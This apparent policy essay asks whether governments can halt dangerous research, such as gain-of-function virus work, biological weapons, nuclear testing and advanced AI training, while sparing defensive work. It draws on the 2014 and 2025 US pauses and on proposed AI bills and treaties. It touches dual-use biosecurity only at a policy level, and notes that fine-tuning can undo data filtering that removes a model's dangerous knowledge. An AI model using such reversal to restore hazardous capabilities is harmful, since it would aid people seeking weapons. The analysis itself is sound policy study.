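| Properties of the result | Mostly warnings, sometimes the genome of a new virus | Possibly a more dangerous virus, or a method for making one | Ways to find faults, and possibly to improve models | New drugs and vaccines, and possibly new toxins |
| Inputs | Sewage or air samples and sequencing machines | Often live dangerous pathogens | A model's weights and some computing power | Biological data and computing power |
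| Access | Health agencies, and the public for most results | A few laboratories until somebody publishes | Anyone, if researchers publish the method | Anyone |
| Can people undo it? | They can stop collecting samples but can't recall published genomes | They can destroy a sample but can't undo an escape or a publication | They can stop using a method but can't recall it once published | No |
| Sensible treatment in a pause | Continue | Decide case by case, before the work starts | Continue, with a check before publishing methods that greatly improve models | Defer, unless tests show that it adds no serious danger |

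The four projects differ much more in the properties of their results, and in how easily those results can be reversed, than in their purpose. The people doing each one could honestly call it beneficial. It also matters whether a decision covers a whole project or only part of it. Officials could let a company train a biological design model and offer it to approved researchers but delay publishing its weights. Similarly, a laboratory could study a virus but withhold the details that would help someone make it.

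Developers may also redesign a project to pass. They could leave viral proteins out of a biological model's training data, which would improve its result on the inputs test. But Maiwald and colleagues found that further training can undo such filtering with little compute, so the official would still need to consider what other people could do with the published model.

### A shield that could encourage attack

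Even a technology that only stops weapons can make war more likely. Nielsen's example is the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts feared it would make the United States more willing to strike first, or frighten the Soviet Union into doing something rash.

A missile shield can be much more useto a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks with everything, 900 missiles get through, so the shield makes little difference. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, it can stop all 100 that the rival has left. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

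The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972. They agreed not to build defences covering their whole territory, and limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. They later reduced the limit to one site. The treaty was selective restraint that deliberately held back defence. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, arguing that it needed protection from countries with small numbers of missiles.

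The American argument for withdrawing had some merit. If an attacker has only ten missiles, a shield that can stop 100 makes an attack pointless. This is why Jonathan Schell wanted countries to keep their defences after abolishing nuclear weapons. The same shield can therefore be dangerous when countries have thousands of warheads but reassuring when they have only a handful, so nobody can classify it by the technology alone.

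Most protections against pandemics don't raise this problem. Cleaner air in one country, for example, gives that country no easy way to attack another. Vaccines are a partial exception because, as Nielsen points out, a country could develop one as part of a biological weapons programme or deny it to a particular group. If every country could make the vaccine, an attacker would gain no advantage from having it. An exemption for vaccine research could therefore require scientists to share their results.

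### Research that can create the threat

*Gain-of-function research* gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, for example by making a lethal bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Researchers hope to learn from it which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for them and companies can prepare vaccines.

The experiment may produce the virus it is meant to guard against. A laboratory accident could release the virus, or somebody else could make it by following the published method. An attacker would still need laboratory skill, but would already know what to make.

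How much research helps defenders depends on the kind of protection they plan to use. Vaccine designers may need to know a lot about a particular virus, but a society that relies more on clean air has less need to find out which virus might come next.

Sandberg suggests putting more effort into vaccines that would work against a whole class of viruses, and building weak points into viruses that scientists modify. A funder could also ask whether researchers could answer their question using a harmless stand-in, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial with novices.

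Some threat research will still be worth doing, especially after a dangerous virus has appeared in nature and defenders need to understand it quickly. The risk is also lower then, because the virus already exists. But exempting all work with a defensive purpose would be a mistake. Governments have sometimes paused threat research while still funding other research on the same viruses.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

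In AI safety, a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful. One common training method has people compare a model's answers, then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that had over 100 times as many parameters. The training gave the smaller model little new knowledge, but it made the model's existing knowledge much easier to use, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

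A related problem is telling whether a safety method has worked. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into an overall score for each model. They then calculated the correlation between this score and the models' results on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

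For well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, the correlation with capability was about 0.8. A developer could therefore report large safety gains on these tests merely by building a more capable model. But more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so they tended to be less safe on that measure.

These correlations show that some tests are bad at distinguishing safety from ability, not that safety research makes models more capable. This matters for a pause because a company could use such a test to pass off ordinary development as exempt safety work. A better test would compare models of similar ability, or check whether a method makes a model safer without changing its other skills.

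Later work shows that defensive research can be separated from dangerous research. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried on small models removed dangerous knowledge and left other abilities intact, so it improved safety without improving general ability. Interpretability research may be harder to separate, since understanding why a model fails may also help someone make it succeed.

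Advanced AI as a whole is even harder to classify. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote because it could help protect against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would consider building it a protective measure. Still, Nielsen finds it at least plausible that protecting the world will require superintelligence. Sandberg advises that reordering works best for technologies that directly affect one problem, and least well for *general-purpose technologies*, which have too many uses to predict. Officials would do better to classify particular AI projects than to put all of AI in one category.

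### Collingridge's dilemma

All five tests depend on knowing something about a project in advance. The British writer David Collingridge argued in 1980 that societies rarely know enough in time, a problem known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist control.

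CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Officials sorting chemicals by their known dangers before then would have approved CFCs. Experts can miss military uses as well. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar, and censors let him publish the work because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

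In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Engineers may not know how a new engine will change society, but they can measure its exhaust, and they already know what those gases do to people's lungs. Dangerous research can also be easier to control than a finished product, because public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers often know one another.

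Parson cautions that pollution rules usually arrived late and caught up only because the damage was gradual enough. Parson expects more trouble from broad, poorly defined fields such as AI and synthetic biology, where the harm depends on how people choose to use a general ability. For these fields, Parson recommends acting earlier, with less knowledge than regulators usually demand, and making the rules easy to tighten or loosen as people learn more.

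The reversibility test is useful here because it requires less foresight. Suppose that a new model would bring a benefit worth 10 if it is safe and do harm worth 50 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Publishing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If waiting a year would reveal whether the model is dangerous but lose a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, because the developer would publish the model only if it is safe. If the developer could instead withdraw a dangerous model quickly and limit the harm to 5, publishing it now would be worth 8.5, which is more than waiting.

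*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) develops this reasoning in a mathematical model in which people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if they learn that the technology is harmful. The model supports speed limits that regulators adjust as they learn, and this result does not depend on the details of how a company learns or what it wants.

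Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If the dangers of an AI model become visible only when many people use it, its developer may learn very little by withholding it for a year. A hosted release partly solves this problem, because the developer can watch how people use the model and still switch it off, which nobody can do with a virus that has escaped.

In response to the dilemma, Sandberg argues that sorting research is still possible and can be worth doing, even if it is unreliable. It is fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new long-lasting poison is bad. Nielsen is more doubtful about cases in between, and wants independent people to keep reviewing which projects count as protective.

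The accuracy needed in sorting depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that half of 100 projects are protective and half are dangerous, and that officials judge 70 per cent of each kind correctly. They allow 35 protective projects and 15 dangerous ones. If a dangerous project does as much harm as a protective one does good, the net benefit equals that of 20 protective projects. Allowing everything or stopping everything would give a net benefit of zero, so rough sorting is better than either.

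If each dangerous project does five times as much harm as a protective one does good, the 15 mistakes outweigh the 35 successes, and stopping everything would be better. In general, if the harm is h times the good, officials have to be right more than h/(h + 1) of the time. That is 83 per cent when h is 5 and just over 99 per cent when h is 100. Nobody can sort research that accurately, so officials should not rely on their overall judgement of a project that could start a pandemic. They can be lenient with a doubtful project that somebody could still stop, but should hold back one whose worst outcome would be catastrophic and permanent.

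## What happened when governments halted only the dangerous part?

The United States has several times stopped a dangerous activity while trying to continue related defensive work. It paused some virus experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in 2025 it began a broader halt that is not yet fully in place. Decades earlier it gave up biological weapons, and after the Cold War it stopped nuclear test explosions. These four cases can be compared by what the government halted, what it exempted, who decided, what defensive work the halt affected, and whether the danger shrank.

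### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two teams of government-funded scientists made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. The US government stepped in after a run of accidents in 2014. According to KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding*, the accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved anthrax and a deadly flu virus. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, adds that officials had found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories.

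On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function projects. The pause applied only to projects that met two conditions (U.S. Government, 2014). The virus had to be influenza, SARS or MERS, a coronavirus then causing outbreaks in the Middle East. Officials also had to have reason to expect that the work would make the virus more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them, by the respiratory route. The U.S. Government (2014) said in its FAQ that it chose these viruses because they spread easily through the air and could cause a pandemic. Every influenza virus counted, including seasonal strains.

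Much research fell outside the pause. Scientists could still test natural viruses, study single genes and run computer models, as long as they did not expect to produce a more dangerous virus. Work on other diseases continued as before, including work on Ebola, which was then causing an epidemic in West Africa. The head of a funding agency could also grant a written exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

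The rules for work already in progress depended on how it was funded. Researchers on government contracts had to stop, while those with grants were supposed to pause voluntarily until their next instalment was due. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, kept accepting new applications, and its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) allowed staff to help scientists redesign experiments to fall outside the pause.

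NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. Its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, wrote to at least 14 institutions about them. By comparison, Shea notes, NIAID issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year.

### What the pause caught by mistake

Within days, researchers took their complaints to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government. On 22 October Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the board that NIH had ordered her by letter to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. The announcement had exempted work on natural viruses, so either NIH's order went further than the rule or NIH had misunderstood her projects.

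The MERS researchers had a different problem, because the rule did cover their work. Kanta Subbarao of NIAID explained that scientists had no rodent in which to test MERS drugs. For SARS, her group had solved this by creating a form of the virus that made mice sicker, and it wanted to do the same for MERS. Mice are mammals, so this counted as gain of function under the definition, although a virus that has adapted to mice isn't necessarily more dangerous to people. The agriculture department concluded that its own work with highly pathogenic bird flu was outside the pause, because it used poultry and did not typically put the viruses into mammals. That may have been sensible, but it shows how much the scope of the pause depended on the word "mammals".

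By 25 November NIH had corrected part of this. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record Dennis Dixon, a NIAID official, telling the board that the agency had never meant to stop surveillance and had sent clarifying letters to all the researchers who received the first ones. The only exceptions Dixon knew of were for public health, such as work on MERS and SARS animal models to develop countermeasures.

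Each agency largely judged its own work. At NIH, a decision went from the programme officer to an internal committee, then to the NIAID director's office and then to the NIH director. An internal board at CDC decided that none of CDC's projects fell under the pause. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, asked whether CDC was applying the right rule and worried that scientists were overstating the merits of gain-of-function research. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied that such experiments were important for creating animal models.

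Denison's answer defended the mouse work well but didn't address the main objection. Lipsitch had told NPR that the issue was research that could create new, virulent and transmissible agents, and a MERS virus that sickens mice is a weak example of that. Both could have been right if the government had split the category of research it paused. John Steel of Emory University suggested roughly this at the same meeting when he asked for the pause to cover only "gain of function of concern."

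### Three years instead of one

The pause had no expiry date and was to end when the government adopted a new policy. The government expected the advisory panels to take six months and the new policy another three, and Paul Duprex, a virologist who opposed the pause, took some comfort from that timetable. But the advisory board did not deliver its recommendations until May 2016.

The health department issued its rules in December 2017, after six years of debate over the H5N1 experiments by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December and added a layer of review for risky grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The pause had lasted three years and two months.

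By then the number of projects had risen from 18 to 21. *Nature* reported that NIH had let ten of them proceed during the pause, while eight flu projects and three MERS projects could not receive federal money until it ended. So NIH had decided that nearly half of the flagged projects either fell outside the definition or deserved an exception.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, another supporter of the pause, estimated in 2014 that a year's work in one laboratory on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. The pause stopped eight flu projects for a little over three years, or about 25 laboratory-years. If all eight had involved such a virus, the pause would have avoided a 0.25 to 2.5 per cent chance of a pandemic.

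That would be a large benefit for a small amount of lost research. But the estimate is disputed. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2011 experiments, thought the risk was far lower, and some of the paused projects were probably less dangerous than the calculation assumes. Part of the risk was only postponed, since the scientists could apply for funding again in 2018. The pause also did nothing about the 2011 methods, which had already been published, or about laboratories in other countries. Shea had warned that the work might move to places with fewer restrictions.

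Reason (2025) reports that the new panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. This could mean that few experiments were dangerous, or that the agencies referred too few to the panel. It was hard to tell which under the rules of the time, because the agencies that funded the research also chose what to refer.

### A broader halt in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH said it would terminate such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy took effect, according to a University of Maine summary of its notice. Some researchers welcomed the order, and Lipsitch supported it cautiously. But several experts told *Science* that its wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk work with high potential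 benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

NIH suspended 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, as *Science* (2026) reported in an article that the Chinese site Huxiu carries in translation. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually regard it as a pandemic threat. Some tuberculosis experiments could still be dangerous, because a drug-resistant strain would seriously threaten anyone who caught it. Suspending some of the other projects is harder to defend, because they studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use a pathogen directly.

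The order had given officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July.

The 2014 pause had named three viruses. The new policy covers any biological agent that can cause disease, and prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

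1. making the agent more harmful;
2. helping it defeat immunity or a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The first item includes *mirror life*, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nobody has made one, but in theory it could threaten all life on Earth. Some scientists think a ban is premature. Still, banning this item would hinder defence the least, because mirror microbes won't emerge from animals such as bats or chickens, and nobody needs one to prepare for a natural outbreak. Banning the second and third items would hinder defence more, because vaccine and drug developers sometimes study how a virus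 might escape a treatment so that they can choose one it will not escape.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A new interagency group will instead monitor biological work that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exemption resembles the one for modelling in 2014, although AI tools can now do far more.

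### Are countermeasures exempt?

According to its opening pages, the policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, and HHS promised to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. But under a footnote to the list of banned outcomes, any benefit from contributing to a countermeasure "should be weighed against" the potential harm to society, so a vaccine project is not automatically exempt.

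That is sounder than a blanket exemption, but someone has to do the weighing. Before applying for funding, a scientist must declare in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the university's committee helps write a risk assessment, and a single independent board then reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board can work faster in a declared emergency or when national security requires it.

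Someone who misses a problem can lose federal funding and be barred from new life-science money for up to five years, and the penalty can extend to the whole university. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year for life sciences, and one doubtful grant is worth $500,000 a year. A five-year ban would cost the university $500 million, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban has an expected cost of $500,000, as much as the grant brings in each year, and a cautious university would drop the project.

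The American Society for Microbiology raised similar objections, saying that the policy's categories are broad and that shutting down the research they cover would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training, though he saw some merit in holding foreign laboratories to American standards. Gigi Gronvall, who had also found gaps in the DNA screening rules, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter rules for over a decade, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive," as quoted by SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw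 Mixed Reviews*.

The government argues that some experiments are never worth the risk and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for them. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also argued that funding agencies should no longer judge their own work. He is right about this, given how the agencies judged themselves in 2014 and how little the later panel saw. The independent board is an improvement, but it would have been a greater one if it had existed before NIH suspended the 40 projects.

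The timetable is unclear because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which points to mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which runs into January 2027. NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to lift the suspension once the guidance and the review board were both in place. In early September, sixteen months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. A project that reached the board in mid-November might not have an answer until February, so it is too early to tell from the board's decisions whether it protects useful research.

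In a separate decision in October, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider at odds with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The July policy contains no such ban. There is a reasonable argument for one, since people can catch a virus while collecting it, and Esvelt feared that researchers would publish the genome of a virus able to start a pandemic. But the ban also limits surveillance by removing one way to learn which viruses might spill over next.

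It is too soon to say whether the danger has shrunk. The funding ban does not cover laboratories funded entirely with private money, although the policy encourages them to follow it. A wider ban would need an act of Congress.

### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. The army had finished destroying its stocks by early 1973. Defensive research, such as work on vaccines, continued at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the army had developed the weapons.

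Nixon gave up less than it may seem. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and its generals had never found much use for germs that acted slowly and might drift back over their own troops. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that a rich nuclear power had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy, and that argument still applies.

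The exemption for defence was wide. Nixon's directive allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defenders needed it to know what to protect against. The government decided what that covered, mostly in secret, and did not always obey the order. A Senate committee discovered in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. Officials called this defensive, while critics thought it came too close to making a weapon.

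Defensive laboratories pose their own danger, because they hold the pathogens and employ people who know how to handle them. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the exempted defensive work supplied the material and the skill for the attack.

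American restraint helped make an international ban possible. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It made an exception for peaceful purposes and did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors, but at about the same time Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug and vaccine organisation that became the centre of their secret weapons programme.

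In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

So the danger from the American programme shrank while the danger from the Soviet one grew. The renunciation may not have caused the Soviet growth, since the Soviet programme was already decades old in 1969 and its leaders might have expanded it whatever Nixon did. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they believed that, the renunciation gave them little reason to hold back.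 But the United States kept its vaccine researchers throughout, and nobody has shown that continuing to make weapons would have improved its defences.

### Ending nuclear tests but not nuclear design

The nuclear case is different because the exempted work was not really defensive. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests, which President Clinton extended the following year. The law would have allowed up to fifteen more tests, mainly to make warheads safer and more reliable, but Clinton chose not to hold them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

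The weapons laboratories received a large research programme called *stockpile stewardship* in place of tests. They simulate explosions on supercomputers, check the simulations against data from more than 1,000 past American tests, and use powerful lasers to reproduce some of the conditions inside a bomb. They also carry out *subcritical* experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories' directors tell the government each year whether they need a test to be sure of the weapons, and they have not asked for one.

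The exemption served a political purpose as well as a technical one. Clinton needed the laboratories' support for a complete ban, and many designers believed that warheads would become unreliable without tests. Money for stewardship made the ban acceptable to people who could otherwise have blocked it. But the exempted work also preserved much of what a disarmer might have hoped would fade. The skills needed for a full test declined, as seen at the Nevada site, but the arsenal remained usable.

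The test ban seems to have limited new dangers. Countries carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since 1998 only North Korea is known to have exploded a device, which it has done six times. A country without test data would find it hard to trust a compact hydrogen bomb, and even an experienced one takes a risk if it deploys a radically new design without testing it. Warhead numbers fell for other reasons, chiefly the end of the Cold War and the arms treaties around it.

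The restraint is also easy to reverse. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume, though his energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Virus pause, 2014–2017 | 2025 order and 2026 policy | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government halted | New money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Federal money for seven kinds of outcome, with any disease agent | Making and keeping the weapons | Nuclear explosions |
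| What it exempted | Natural viruses, modelling and urgent work | Computational work; countermeasures count as a benefit | Defensive research | Simulation, subcritical experiments and maintenance |
| Who decided borderline cases | The agencies that paid for or did the work | NIH at first, then scientists, universities and an independent board | The government, mostly in secret | Presidents, advised by the laboratories |
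| Defensive work it caught | Flu surveillance and MERS animal models | Antibody studies and perhaps some tuberculosis work | None that is well documented | Tests intended to make warheads safer |
| Did the danger shrink? | Perhaps slightly | Too early to tell | In America, yes; in the Soviet Union it grew | New designs became harder; old arsenals remained |

Defensive programmes survived all four halts, which is evidence that a government can stop one activity without losing the protections next to it. The losses were at the boundary between what was halted and what was allowed. In both virus cases, officials drew that boundary in a hurry, based on the property they expected a result to have, and caught work they probably didn't mean to catch. In 2014 NIH began to correct this within about five weeks, because the announcement already exempted natural viruses and named an official who could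 grant exceptions. The projects suspended in 2025 had to wait for someone to write the rules.

Both virus halts also outlasted their timetables because each was to end when officials finished a new policy, and the officials faced no penalty for finishing late. A fixed expiry date would have put the pressure on officials instead of scientists, although it might have let dangerous work restart before any rules were ready.

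None of the halts bound everyone who could do the dangerous work. This mattered least for the virus experiments, because preventing an accident in Wisconsin is a gain whatever laboratories elsewhere do. It mattered most for biological weapons, where a rival could use the time to get ahead.

Even so, four cases are too few to show that selective restraint works. Governments chose these halts partly because they had little to lose. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals hardly wanted, Clinton stopped tests after the laboratories had done over a thousand, and the 2014 pause affected about twenty projects. None of these halts required a profitable industry to stop making its main product. A government that tried to halt something valuable might face much stronger pressure to widen the exemptions.

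The results are also hard to measure, because each halt was meant to prevent a rare disaster and nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. Suppose a halt cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 95 per cent with the halt and 90 per cent without it, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence that the halt had worked. Failures such as stalled mouse experiments or a hidden Soviet programme are easier to see, which can make restraint look worse than it was. All four decisions also came from one country, in fields where it had unusual power over the money, the laboratories or the weapons.

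## Could a pause on advanced AI leave defensive and safety work running?

Each of those four halts covered a fairly narrow activity, such as exploding a bomb or making a flu virus more contagious. Advanced AI is harder to halt selectively, because one model can find flaws in a browser, help design a vaccine and answer a company's letters. A pause has to stop dangerous progress without stopping the people who use the same models for protection, and the main proposals try to do this in quite different ways.

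In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, but the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have since said they would slow down if others did, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

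### An American bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that beats people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on less extreme systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

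The threshold determines most of what the bill spares. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was above it, so the pause would cover large general-purpose models but not smaller ones. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists no exemption for safety research, medicine or the military, though so short a document would have little room for one.

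How a pause defines development matters a lot to defenders. On a strict reading, a company that retrains an existing model to repair its safeguards is developing advanced AI. If the pause covered such repairs, hosted models would lose one of their main advantages over published weights.

The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call describes this as a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes one of them, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign for officials to monitor. The difference matters in biology, because a model with enough knowledge to design a good vaccine may also be able to help with a weapon. A ban would block both uses, but officials who treated the ability as a warning sign could ask who has access to the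 model and what its filters block.

The definition of superintelligence also affects which tools defenders could keep using. The one-page summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but press accounts of the introduced bill mention only systems that exceed it. Today's best models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks, so the wider wording might have permanently banned tools that defenders already use.

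The AI pause has no fixed end date. The 2014 virus pause was also meant to end when officials finished a new policy, and it lasted more than three years instead of nine months. For the AI pause, officials would first have to set up and staff a department.

The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That might work for a hosted model, but not for one whose weights were public.

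The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, although some employees of leading AI companies support it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured.

An earlier bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would instead stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Researchers could still train whatever they liked on existing machines, so the bill would spare almost every kind of work, dangerous or defensive. But everyone would have to share a limited supply of computing power, and a vaccine laboratory might have trouble outbidding a company that sells chatbots.

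### A treaty between rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants a much stricter halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

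MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes letting anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and a technical body would monitor it. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. *Post-training*, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, would be capped at 10²³.

The ban would therefore start at a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight models from 2025, and under the ban nobody could legally train another at that scale. A defender who wanted a purpose-built model might have to train it with less computing power than was used for a model an attacker can download for free. Scher and colleagues expect that better training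 methods would narrow the gap, but the treaty also restricts research into such methods.

The treaty lets people keep using existing AI and permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The technical body could also authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. But Scher and colleagues concede that the world would go without some beneficial abilities.

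The limit of 10²³ operations on post-training leaves developers room to repair existing models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A developer could therefore train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion more tokens before reaching the limit, far more than is normally needed to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Safety research that trains models from scratch would have more trouble. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from their training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. By the same rule, each full run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, more than twice the level at which monitoring begins. Under the treaty, inspectors from both countries would have had to approve the experiment. They probably would have, but the team trained several versions, and a slow approval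 for each could have delayed the project considerably.

Approval would be even harder to get for cyber defence, because an American system that finds software flaws could protect American hospitals or break into Chinese ones. A Chinese inspector would have good reason to object. The exemption is most likely to work for defences that give neither country an advantage, such as a vaccine or a safety method that both could use.

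The treaty would also affect some existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly less than the 1.4 terabytes that the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, would fill. Running Kimi K3 at a useful speed would therefore usually require a monitored facility. Many smaller models would still run on unmonitored hardware.

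### Limits on how capable a model may be

Both proposals limit the computing power used for training. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting AI's capabilities instead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

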